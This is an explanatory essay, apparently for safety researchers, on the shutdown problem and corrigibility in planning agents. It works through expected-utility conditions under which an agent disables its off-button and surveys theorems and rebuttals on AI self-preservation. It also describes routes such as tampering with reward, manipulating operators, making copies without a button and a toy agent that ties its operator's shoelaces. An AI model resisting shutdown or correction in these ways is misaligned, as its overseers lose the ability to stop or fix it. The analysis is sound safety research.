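# Shutdown and corrigibility in agents that choose actions by simulating outcomes

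## How a simulating agent decides, and what the shutdown problem asks of it

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that shuts down when its operator (the person entitled to switch it off) presses a shutdown button, that neither prevents nor causes the press, and that otherwise does its work competently. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues posed the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), and Thornley gave it this three-part form in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024).

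Most programs don't raise this problem. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero plans its moves by looking ahead, but, as Thornley points out, it has no knowledge that people could shut it down and no way to stop them. The problem arises when an agent can predict that the shutdown button will be pressed and can act to make that less likely. Whether it does so depends on how it chooses among its available actions.

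### Simulate, score, choose

A simulating agent, or planner, chooses an action in four steps. First, it lists the actions it could take. Its world model then predicts the possible outcomes of each action and the probability of each outcome. Next, a utility function assigns each outcome a number. Finally, the agent averages these numbers for each action, weighting each outcome by its probability, and takes the action with the highest average.

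Decision theorists call that average the expected utility of the action:

EU(a) = Σₒ p(o; a) · U(o)

Here p(o; a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, U(o) is the number the utility function assigns to o, and Σ means adding up over all outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it means staying dry but having to carry it, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Since 5 is more than 4, the person takes the umbrella.

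The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the 5, 0 and 10 are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the three outcomes keep their ranking, but leaving the umbrella at home now scores higher, 4.4 to 4. So we need to know how much an agent prefers running to being off, not just that it does. A utility function doesn't have to measure self-interest. It can score chess games won or money given to charity, and leave out the agent's own welfare.

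Engineers already build planners of roughly this kind. The robot planner in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) searches for the sequence of movements whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal, carries out the first movement and plans again. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar routine to an agent based on a language model. The agent proposes a few actions, a world model predicts in words what each would lead to, an evaluator scores each prediction from 0 to 100, with lower scores being better, and a controller uses the scores to decide. With one of the three language models tested, the agent solved 65.7% of 134 household tasks in a single trial, compared with 20.1% for a standard agent that commits to one proposal at a time. On science tasks with a different language model, it did slightly worse than the standard agent.

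These planners only approximate the ideal procedure. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) executed the action sequences that two published planners had considered and compared the results with the planners' scores. For one planner, on a maze task with a small search, the final candidates included a successful sequence in 90.3% of episodes, but the top-scored sequence succeeded in only 56.2%. The survey *Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that prediction errors grow the further ahead a planner looks, and that comparing more candidates makes it more likely that a scoring error will lead the planner to choose a wrong one. The arguments about shutdown mostly concern the ideal procedure, but a real planner that forecasts its operator poorly might leave alone a shutdown button that the ideal planner would disable, or the reverse.

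### Three steps and a button

Soares and colleagues model the shutdown button in three time steps. The agent first takes an action, a₁. The programmers then either press the button or leave it, and the agent makes an observation, o, that shows whether they pressed it. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a₂, such as shutting down or carrying on. The utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) scores the whole sequence.

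It is easiest to start at the end. By the time of the final action the agent has its observation, so it simply picks whatever scores best:

A₂(a₁, o) = argmax over a₂ of U(a₁, o, a₂)

("Argmax" stands for the action that makes the expression after it as large as possible.) The first action is harder, because the agent does not yet know whether a press will come. It maximises the expected utility:

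A₁ = argmax over a₁ of Σₒ p(o; a₁) · U(a₁, o, A₂(a₁, o))

Most of what follows depends on two features of this second formula. The probability p(o; a₁) depends on the first action, so the agent can choose an action because of its effect on the chance of a press. A₂ also appears inside the sum, so the agent has to forecast its own last action to score its first.

Suppose running to the end of the task is worth 10 and being off is worth 0. The operator will press the button with probability 0.2, and we assume for now that a press always ends in shutdown. The agent can start by leaving the button alone or by disabling it. Disabling it rules out shutdown but reduces the outcome's value by 1, for example through lost time.

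- Leave the button alone: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- Disable the button: 10 − 1 = 9

The agent disables the button because it scores an action that makes shutdown less likely above leaving the button alone. The literature calls this an incentive to resist.

The general condition takes two lines. Write V for the value of running to the end, W for the value of being off, p for the probability of a press and c for the cost of disabling. Leaving the button alone scores (1 − p)V + pW, which is the same as V − p(V − W). Disabling it scores V − c. The agent therefore disables the button whenever

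p(V − W) > c

that is, whenever the probability of a press, times the loss from being off, exceeds the cost of disabling. In the example 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than 1. With a press probability of 0.05 the left side would be 0.5, and the agent would leave the button alone, at 9.5 against 9. If disabling works only some of the time, and merely lowers the probability of a press from p to q, then p − q takes the place of p.

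Soares and colleagues prove a more general version. For any action that makes a press less likely but sets back the task, there is a threshold score for shutdown below which the agent prefers that action to the default. In the running example, their formula gives a threshold of 5. An agent that scored shutdown at 5 would be indifferent between disabling the button and leaving it alone, since 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 1, but at 4 it would disable the button.

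An agent's capability matters mainly through its effect on c. For a weak agent, c is in effect infinite, because disabling the button is not among the actions it can consider. Soares and colleagues expect trouble only once an agent can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, manipulating the programmers or building new agents that have no button.

### No wish to survive

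Being off scores 0 only because the task then goes unfinished; the agent places no value on survival itself. If a second machine were ready to finish the job just as well, being off would also be worth 10, and the agent would leave its button alone because disabling it would lower the score by 1. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) write that such self-preservation is "not caused by a built-in instinct". They also report the opposite opinion, that an AI has no reason to resist unless somebody programs self-preservation into it. The running example refutes that as a general claim. Its designer specified only a task, a forecast and a rule for choosing, and the agent resists because resisting scores higher.

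In a 1951 radio address quoted by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Alan Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep thinking machines subservient. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that this could be harder than it sounds. In the transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so actions that let someone turn it off score very low, and it acts to prevent a shutdown. An article on the site of Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, says the programmer "did not explicitly build any kind of self-protection" into the robot. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell making a similar point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

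The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis, which he calls instrumental convergence. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them whatever they ultimately value. The first case he discusses is self-preservation. An agent whose goal lies some way in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drives" for such tendencies because it suggests a psychological tug, whereas people can do things for instrumental reasons, such as filing tax returns, without having a drive to do them.

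Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. The argument fails for what Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, calls "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off. Bostrom notes that software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. In the general condition, a good copy elsewhere brings W close to V, so the agent has almost nothing to gain by disabling the button.

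More recently, Thorstad (2026) goes further in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepting that staying on helps with a wide range of single goals but pointing out that an agent may have many goals at once, and that some of them, such as respect for human preferences, may count against staying on. The agent's choice depends on all of its goals and how it weighs them. In the running example, if the agent also lost 2 points for acting against its operator's wishes, disabling the button would score 7, and leaving it alone would still score 8. So the informal argument makes it plausible that V exceeds W for many goals, but the condition also depends on the size of the gap and the other entries in the utility function, which the argument does not fix. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test the thesis and found that, even for randomly selected desires, rational choice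 leans towards preserving those desires and leaving less to chance.

### Five requirements

Suppose the programmers want an agent whose scoring does not produce this result. Soares and colleagues start with two utility functions: U_N, the programmers' best attempt at writing down the agent's normal goals, and U_S, which rewards shutting down. U_N may be wrong, which is why the programmers want a shutdown button. They have to combine the two functions into a single function U that meets five requirements.

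1. If someone presses the button, U must favour shutting down. An agent halfway through a job could either stop or finish, and U_N on its own may well score finishing higher.
2. U must not favour preventing the press. Standing in front of the button would break this requirement, and so would talking the programmers out of using it.
3. U must not favour causing the press. If shutdown scores too well, an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm so that alarmed programmers press it.
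4. U must favour building other agents only in so far as they obey shutdown commands too. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that begins a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. If that software ignores the button, a press stops the agent while the machines keep going.
5. In all other respects the agent should maximise U_N. Without this requirement a machine that never did anything would pass.

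Safety depends partly on whether agents are useful. Thornley warns that if researchers have to make agents useless to get them to shut down, developers may choose to build useful agents that do not shut down.

The third requirement is disputed. Thorstad drops it, arguing that an agent whose actions are about to lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. That seems right for an agent that raises an alarm, but the argument doesn't cover one that causes the danger in order to get switched off. A replacement requirement would have to distinguish between these agents.

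The fourth requirement conflicts with the fifth. Making the machinery respond to the button takes time and computing power that the agent could use for the project, and Soares and colleagues have no answer to how much it should give up. If the agent had to ensure this no matter what, it might spend its resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. A later proposal, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), is meant to satisfy the other four requirements directly but needs an extension to satisfy the fourth. Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can do so across a class of environments in which the agent can also tamper with its own reward.

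Soares and colleagues chose shutdown because it is a crude form of correction simple enough to study. They did not expect anyone to fit these particular buttons to real agents. They call the wider property corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the fault, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems. An agent can accept shutdown but lack the other properties, for instance by resisting any change to its goals. The narrower term "shutdown-corrigible" means only that an agent tolerates or assists being shut down.

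Theorems can address how many utility functions satisfy p(V − W) > c, but whether a particular agent satisfies it depends largely on the designer, who can change almost every part of the calculation. The designer can subtract points from any simulated future in which the agent disobeys. The forecast A₂ can have the agent either obey after a press or carry on. Being off can score something other than 0. Under utility indifference, the designer adjusts this score so that the agent expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed. The agent can plan as if none of its actions affected the button. It can be uncertain about U, in which case the agent may learn from a press something about what the operator values. Its preferences can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, so that a single score for each outcome can't represent them. The last step, taking a maximum over outcomes, is also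 optional, because an agent can instead predict which action comes next, as a language model predicts text.

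## How general the incentive to resist shutdown is

A planner that maximises expected utility disables its shutdown button when p(V − W) is greater than c. This result doesn't establish how many agents would do so, or whether agents that choose in other ways would too. Thornley proves three theorems that apply to any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions, whether or not it computes expected utility.

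### Preventing, leaving and causing a press

Thornley considers an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects a press with some probability. Trying to prevent a press lowers this probability, and trying to cause one raises it. If the operator then presses the button, the agent shuts down at once. Otherwise, it carries on. For now, the three actions affect only the chance of a press, so tampering with the button uses no resources.

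Each action gives the agent a lottery, meaning a set of possible trajectories with a probability for each. (A trajectory is one complete course of events, from the agent's start to its shutdown.) The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs and may be wrong. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It reasons backwards from the next step. For each action, and for each state the button might then be in, it predicts what it would go on to choose or get, and it judges the action by these predictions. Thornley calls this backward induction. The planner described earlier does the same when it puts its forecast A₂ inside the sum.
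- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind how the probability is split between them.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

Under the First Theorem, an agent that meets all six assumptions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to get without one to what it expects to get after one. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause a press. In outline, the proof uses backward induction to turn each action into a gamble between the same two prospects. The last assumption then makes the agent choose the gamble with the best chance of the prospect it prefers. The strength of the preference doesn't matter,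 because the agent gives up nothing by tampering. In the running example, this means c is 0, so any V above W is enough.

To be sure that the agent leaves its button alone, a designer has to break one of these assumptions, and Thornley finds no easy candidate. An agent without backward induction doesn't look even one step ahead, so it is hard to see how it could be useful. The assumption about better chances seems necessary for sensible choice under uncertainty. The most natural one to break is the agent's indifference to having tampered. The dispute with Thorstad, discussed below, centres on whether training can do that reliably.

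### Few useful agents are indifferent to the button

The First Theorem doesn't apply to an agent that has no preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed. The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will seldom lack such a preference. It adds one assumption, completeness, which means that given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Exact indifference is easily broken, because if the agent is indifferent between X and Y and prefers Z to X, even slightly, it must also prefer Z to Y.

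Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. It might run for a short or a long time, and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either case. When the running time is the same, it prefers more facts to fewer, since otherwise it would be bad at its job. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a long run with 3 facts to that short run. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. There are 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, so it can be indifferent about at most 6 and must have a preference about when it shuts down in at least 30.

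The theorem doesn't determine the direction of these preferences. The same agent might prefer a short run with 5 facts to a long run with none, and would then try to get its button pressed. So the first two theorems together predict interference with the button, and resisting shutdown is only one form of it. An agent might avoid this result if its preferences are incomplete, meaning that it leaves some pairs of lotteries unranked. Thornley's later work builds on this idea.

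### Patience and the planning horizon

Tampering with the shutdown button usually requires an agent to give something up, such as time it could spend on its task. A designer might hope that this loss is enough to keep the agent away from the button. The Third Theorem is about how much an agent will give up to tamper with it.

Suppose an agent can get i units of its goal now and j units later, or i units now followed by shutdown. Suppose also that it is modestly patient, meaning that it would give up e units now for a large enough gain later and turn down e extra units now to avoid a large enough loss later. If its preferences are complete, it prefers the first option, prefers the second, or is indifferent between them.

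- The agent prefers carrying on to shutdown. It likes i − e now with the larger amount later even better than i and j, so by transitivity it prefers that to i now and shutdown. It will accept e units less now on a course that avoids shutdown.
- The agent prefers shutdown to carrying on. Then it prefers i now and shutdown to i + e now with the smaller amount later. It will forgo e units now on a course that ends in shutdown.
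- The agent is indifferent. Then both results hold.

The more patient the agent, the larger e can be. Thornley's theorem establishes that such trades exist for any patient agent with complete and transitive preferences, including one that is indifferent between carrying on and shutting down in the original comparison. Each trade also changes the later payoff, so Thornley has not proved that the agent would accept a loss to avoid shutdown whatever the later payoff.

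In Thornley's example, the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which seems a low standard for a useful agent to meet. It is also indifferent between being off for a step and discovering nothing in that step. It will therefore give up all 50 facts at the first step, and use everything it would have put into finding them to avoid a shutdown at the second step, so that it can discover 101 facts then.

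The running example gives an exact threshold. Let the agent pay the cost of 1 now and receive the value of the finished task n steps later, and let it multiply a payoff by d for each step of delay, where d is between 0 and 1. Leaving the button alone is then worth 8dⁿ and disabling it is worth 10dⁿ − 1. The agent disables the button when

2dⁿ > 1, that is, when dⁿ > 0.5

This requires d above 0.5 with a delay of one step, above about 0.933 with ten steps, and above about 0.993 with a hundred. An agent with d = 0.9 that faces a delay of ten steps scores leaving the button alone at 2.79 and disabling it at 2.49, so it leaves the button alone. A planner that stops its simulation before the tenth step also leaves the button alone, because its predictions include the cost of disabling it but not the benefit.

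An agent that discounts the future heavily enough to leave the button alone is also less useful. If it won't give up 1 unit of value now to gain 2 units ten steps later by disabling the button, it will refuse every other action with the same trade-off. With d = 0.9, it will turn down anything that doesn't return nearly three times what it gives up within ten steps, including preparation, repairs and learning that its operator would want it to do. Thornley accepts that impatience might help, but points out that any degree of it makes the agent less useful, and that an agent with any patience left would still give up some value to tamper with the button. Preventing tampering then depends on whether people can make it require a larger sacrifice than the agent would accept.

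Discounting may also only postpone the problem, because the number of steps until the payoff, n, falls as the task nears its end. Suppose the operator might still press the button with probability 0.2, and disabling it still reduces the agent's utility by 1. The agent with d = 0.9 will disable the button once the payoff is six steps away, because the payoff then keeps 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, of its value after discounting.

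### Counting reward functions

Thornley's theorems don't determine whether an agent will want its button pressed or unpressed. Separate work compares how common the two preferences are by counting the goals that lead to each. It represents goals as reward functions, which assign a number to each possible state of the world. The agent tries to maximize the discounted sum of the numbers for the states it visits.

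Suppose a very patient agent can stay permanently in any one of nine running states or in the off state, and it chooses the one with the highest reward per step. If we assign ten different reward values to these states in every possible order, the off state gets the highest value in one-tenth of the arrangements. In the other nine-tenths, the agent avoids shutdown, even though nobody designed the rewards to penalize it. The off state is at a disadvantage only because it is one of ten options and the agent can't leave it.

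In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove that most reward functions make it best for an agent to keep its options open in environments with certain symmetries. This large class includes many environments where someone can shut the agent down. They define an agent's power in a state, roughly, as the best it can achieve from there, averaged over many reward functions. For example, if each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the off state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

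Most reward functions, but not all, favor avoiding shutdown. A reward function that gives reward only in the off state makes shutdown the best choice, and an agent with that function will shut down no matter how many other functions favor staying on. The effect also depends on how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. When d is 0, the agent considers only the next state. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, every state the agent can reach next is equally likely to be the best, however many options lie beyond it.

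These results concern agents that choose perfectly in a world they can fully observe. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop both conditions. They show that it is enough for an agent's decision procedure to be retargetable, meaning that rearranging the rewards can redirect its choice, and for more rearrangements to redirect it towards having options than away from them. Their examples include agents that learn from experience. This matters for real planners, which search imperfectly and make prediction errors but still pursue different outcomes when those outcomes are scored differently.

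However, developers train agents rather than pick their reward functions at random, and training rules out most goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Several goals can fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, which fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

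Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where nothing it can reach from there occurred in training. Training says nothing about the rewards of these unvisited states, so any rearrangement of them fits the training equally well. The argument is a swap:

1. Start with a reward function that makes shutdown the best choice. Say the off state pays 10, and some running state pays 2 on each visit. The agent can return to the running state again and again, which is worth three visits once later visits are discounted. Shutdown is worth 10 and carrying on is worth 6.
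2. Exchange the two rewards. The off state now pays 2 and the running state pays 10 on each visit. Shutdown is worth 2 and carrying on is worth 30, so the agent avoids shutdown.
3. Repeat the exchange with every other state the agent can keep returning to. If there are n of them, each reward function that favours shutdown has n partners that oppose it.

So at least n out of every n + 1 of these reward functions lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

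The swap depends on two modelling choices. First, the agent collects the reward for being off only once but can collect the running state's reward repeatedly. The discounted number of visits to the running state must therefore exceed one, which requires a patient agent. If the agent needs ten steps longer to reach a state where it can stay than to reach the off state, d must be above about 0.835. Second, Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative. If the off state's reward is −1 and the running state's is −2 per visit, again with three visits, shutting down gives a total of −1 and running gives −6. After the swap, the totals are −2 and −3, so shutting down is still better. An agent that receives only negative rewards while running would have reason to shut down early.

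Even where the mathematics holds, the number of goals that favour resisting shutdown is weak evidence about what any particular agent will do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results which depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give only limited support to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. It also argues that such results are likely to predict behaviour better where agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

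### An impossibility result for a single reward

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proves without counting that no single reward function can meet all five requirements in environments with three special features. The agent has an off action, after which its reward is always 0. It also has a tampering action, which replaces all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. Finally, there are catastrophic states, which people regard as terrible but which give the agent a positive reward.

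The proof deals with these features one at a time, and the part about shutdown is the weakest. Since being off is worth 0, the agent won't switch itself off in any situation where staying on is worth more than 0. This is the same comparison between V and W, with W fixed at 0. Nayebi assumes rather than proves that there is a situation where staying on is worth more than 0.

The result holds in every situation because the agent can take the tampering action. If ordinary rewards never exceed 10 a step, tampering yields more than 20 a step forever, so no plan without tampering can match it. An agent that tampers has stopped pursuing its task, which violates the fifth requirement whatever it does about its button. If the constant also replaces the 0 that the agent would receive when off, an agent that has already tampered loses nothing by shutting down, so it may even become indifferent to the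 button. The part about catastrophes uses an environment designed so that the agent can reach a large reward only by passing through a catastrophe.

Without the tampering action, the result shows only that the agent stays on if staying on is worth more than shutting down. Tampering also appeals only to an agent that chooses actions by the total reward it will actually receive. A planner that scores simulated futures with its present utility function would give a future full of altered rewards a low score, because the task goes undone in that future. Nayebi's result is a good reason not to rely on a single reward signal that the agent can alter, and it motivates the paper's design, which keeps several separate rewards in strict order of priority. But it adds little to the case that planners in general resist shutdown.

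### What changes when someone asks

Thorstad disputes that these theorems show it is hard to build competent agents that will shut down on request when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad does not challenge the mathematics of the theorems.

The objection to Thornley is that the model has no step at which the operator asks the agent to shut down, and such a request might change what the agent prefers. A dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk prefers to eat it until told to drop it, and then prefers to drop it. Similarly, an agent might prefer running to being off until somebody asks it to shut down, and then prefer being off. Thorstad adds a request to the model and argues that it can change the agent's choice in two ways.

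A request is evidence. People seldom interrupt a useful machine for nothing, so the agent should now think it more likely that carrying on will end badly. In the running example, suppose the request persuades the agent that there is a 1% chance of a disaster that its utility function scores at −1,000. Carrying on is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, which is less than being off. All six of Thornley's assumptions can still hold, but the preference they act on has reversed. (An agent unsure of its own goal could also learn from the request what the operator values.)

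The agent may also care about the request itself. If it gives weight to human preferences, it won't be indifferent between obeying the request and ignoring it, so Thornley's assumption about tampering fails.

Both effects are possible, but neither follows from the request alone. Suppose the request makes a press certain and changes nothing else in the agent's calculation. Disabling the button is still worth 9, but leaving it alone is now worth 0 instead of 8. An agent that loses 2 points for acting against its operator's wishes would have left the button alone before the request, by 8 to 7, but disables it afterward, by 7 to 0. The penalty would have to exceed 9 points for the agent to leave the button alone after the request. Likewise, the chance of a disaster affects the agent's choice only if its utility function scores the disaster badly, and a function that counts only finished tasks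 might not.

The best reply on Thornley's behalf is therefore that a developer could not be sure what training had taught the agent. A developer can penalise an agent for blocking access to its shutdown button until it stops. But the agent could also hide its actions, make misleading arguments against a shutdown, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that have no button. After training against each of these, the developer would not know whether the agent had learned a general aversion to interfering or only to avoid those particular actions. The developer also would not know how strong the aversion was. An agent that behaved well in training, when the stakes were small, might later meet an opportunity large enough to outweigh it. The numbers above are an example of this second problem.

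Thorstad answers that developers need to train in this particular aversion only if their agents are otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. Thornley argues that agents won't always do what people want, but this falls far short of showing that an agent would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Thorstad says defenders of the argument could try to close the gap by showing that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, but they would have to argue for that separately.

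Thorstad is right that the theorems alone don't make catastrophic resistance likely. They take the agent's preferences as given, and an agent could have preferences that give a shutdown request enough weight for it to comply. Thornley's point still applies to assurance. An engineer who wants to be confident that an agent will accept shutdown needs to know how much weight it gives to a request compared with everything else it might gain, and nobody can yet measure that in a trained system.

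### Are all the remaining goals equally likely?

The 90% in the swap argument is a share of reward functions. It is a probability only if an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function consistent with its training, which Krakovna and Kramar list among their simplifying assumptions. Thorstad thinks this assumption is implausible. If you came across someone's unattended snake, you could steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away. Although you have never been in this situation, it would be absurd to put your chance of walking away at one in four, and more absurd to lower it whenever someone thought of another option. You have learned what theft is, and you can apply that here. Trained AI systems also learn general features of situations and apply them to new ones, so an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar settings may well honour them in an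 unfamiliar one.

The swap argument also works under a weaker assumption, and it can then be used to calculate how strongly training must favour shutdown. Suppose training makes each reward function that favours shutdown w times as likely as each one that opposes it. The chance that the agent shuts down is then at most w/(w + n), where n is the number of states it can return to. For the agent to be more likely than not to shut down, w must exceed nine if there are nine such states, and a thousand if there are a thousand.

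That is a more defensible claim, but the snake example still counts against it. There are countless things to do with a snake, but ordinary moral learning overcomes all of these reasons to steal one at once, because it applies to the concept of theft rather than to a list of options. A large n is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave if its training covered anything like shutdown. The argument still applies where training covered nothing similar, and Thorstad grants that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests. CoinRun partly supports both sides. The agent learned a goal its designers had not intended, but that goal was one of two simple goals that fitted the training, rather than a random draw from every possible reward function.

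### Override as a cost for almost any goal

More recently, Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes an argument that doesn't rely on counting. It starts from the fact that most goals take time. If people can stop the agent or change its goal before it finishes, its expected success is lower by p(V − W), the quantity from the general condition, which is 2 in the running example. This calculation doesn't depend on what the goal is, so Clark needs no assumption about which goals are common.

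This helps answer Gallow, who concluded, in a passage Clark quotes, that we should not give "better than even odds" to an agent with randomly selected desires promoting its own survival. Clark replies that the loss follows directly for any goal that requires the agent to keep running. Stated this generally, the claim is, as Clark admits, nearly true by definition. It doesn't cover goals that the agent can hand over to another system or complete by starting a process that no longer needs it. The argument is different for goals that consist in human welfare, which rule out getting rid of people but may not rule out manipulating the few who control the off switch.

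Clark also concedes that the argument fails for an agent that expects the override to correct something. The agent might be unsure of its goal, or it might be certain of its goal but expect to make mistakes in pursuing it and expect its operator to catch them.

The running example shows how much this exception covers. So far it has assumed that carrying on would be worth 10 even when the operator presses the button. Suppose instead that the operator tends to press when something has gone wrong, and that carrying on in those cases would be worth only m. Leaving the button alone is still worth 8. Disabling it is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × m − 1, which is more than 8 only if m is above 5. If the operator mostly presses on runs that would have ended at 4, or in disaster, the agent does better by leaving the button alone, even if it has no doubt about its goal and no respect for anyone's wishes. The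 V in the general condition should therefore be the value of carrying on in the cases where the operator would press. The agent will estimate that value to be lower if it believes the operator is competent. An agent confident that it makes no mistakes has no such reason to leave the button alone.

Where the override can only lower the agent's payoff, the agent still has to find a response that gains more than it loses, and Clark compares several. An attempt to remove the override can fail and provoke the shutdown it was meant to prevent. Suppose disabling the button works with probability q, a failed attempt leads to certain shutdown, and the attempt lowers the payoff by 1 either way. The attempt is then worth 10q − 1, which exceeds the 8 from leaving the button alone only if q is above 0.9. The agent takes less risk if it makes itself hard to replace or influences the people who decide whether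 to press the button. Clark compares this with employees and firms, which almost never try to remove those with authority over them but often lobby them, withhold information from them or become too important to shut down.

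## Penalising disobedience in the simulated future: two small programs

A planner scores whole predicted futures, so a designer can subtract points from any future in which the agent ignores a shutdown signal. Lumi Pakkanen wrote two small programs that try this out. Kaj Sotala presented the first in a LessWrong forum post, *Corrigible omniscient AI capable of making clones*, dated 22 March 2015 on the mirror site GreaterWrong. An objection to the first program led to the second.

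### An agent that declines to turn evil

In the first program, the agent can do ordinary work, which earns one point, or take an action called "turn evil". Turning evil immediately earns more points but changes the agent so that it no longer responds to a shutdown signal. The agent simulates the history that would follow each action. It assumes that a shutdown signal will arrive at the end of every history, and its utility function subtracts a very large number of points if the agent doesn't respond.

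Suppose ordinary work scores 1 a step, turning evil scores 5, ignoring the signal scores −1,000, and the agent acts three times before the signal comes. Working throughout and then shutting down scores 3. Turning evil, working twice and ignoring the signal scores 5 + 2 − 1,000 = −993, so the agent works.

A commenter thought this made the problem trivial, because the agent already knew that turning evil was the worst outcome. Sotala replied that the utility function doesn't say this. On its own, turning evil scores higher than the alternative. It gets a low score only once the world model predicts that it leads to the agent ignoring the signal. The advantage is that the designer doesn't have to anticipate which actions might lead to disobedience, because any action that the world model predicts will end the same way gets the same penalty.

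The assumption that a signal always arrives matters too. If the agent used its own estimate of the chance of a signal, it would multiply the penalty by that chance. Turning evil gains 4 points in the example, so the agent would turn evil if it thought the chance of a signal was below 0.4%.

Sotala also considered whether the agent could get round the check by altering its prediction engine, the part of the program that acts as its world model. An altered engine might wrongly predict that turning evil was harmless. The plan fails for the following reason:

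1. Altering the engine is itself an action, so the agent first simulates it, using the engine it has now.
2. The present engine predicts that the altered agent would misjudge turning evil, do it, and then ignore the signal.
3. The present utility function subtracts the penalty from that history, so the agent leaves its engine alone.

The agent scores a future by what it now predicts would happen, not by what the altered agent would believe, so an ignored signal still counts as ignored even if the altered agent holds a false belief. This requires the present engine to predict correctly what the altered agent would do, and to look far enough ahead to reach the signal. A real planner might fail at either, but the agent in Sotala's title is omniscient. The title also mentions clones, and whether the check covers them depends on how the designer words the penalty. If the penalty covers only signals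 that the original agent ignores, a clone's disobedience is not penalised.

The commenter accepted this as a good model of goal stability, in which an agent keeps its present goals from changing, but did not think it had much to do with corrigibility yet. The programmers had told the agent in advance that ignoring a signal was bad, and the agent protected that rating. The commenter wanted to see an agent discover an unforeseen way to manipulate its programmers into not pressing the button, and still conclude that doing so would be bad. This is slightly stricter than the second of the five requirements, which an agent with no reason to manipulate anyone would already meet.

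Goal stability can also work against correction. Suppose the programmers realise that they gave points for the wrong kind of work and want to install a different utility function. The agent simulates a future in which it has the new function and uses the old one to give that future a low score. The same procedure that kept it from turning evil now gives it a reason not to let the programmers fix their mistake. Soares and colleagues expect this by default, even from an agent that fully understands that its programmers meant to give it another goal.

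### The operator's shoelaces

Pakkanen tested the objection with a second program, and the agent did what the commenter had feared. The program has four locations: a yard, a lounge, a forbidden room and a control room. The agent starts in the yard and a human operator in the lounge. Work in the forbidden room earns 3 points a step and work anywhere else earns 1. The agent loses 1,000 points if it ignores the shutdown signal, and it again assumes that a signal will come. If the agent enters the forbidden room, the operator walks to the control room to send the signal. But the agent can first go to the lounge and tie the operator's shoelaces together so that the operator can't move.

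The scores below use a horizon of ten steps and timings chosen for illustration. Each move takes one step and earns no points, as does tying the shoelaces. If the operator can walk, they send the signal after the agent has worked in the forbidden room for two steps. Otherwise, the signal arrives at the end of the tenth step.

| Plan | Points for work | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the yard for ten steps, then obey | 10 × 1 = 10 | 0 | 10 |
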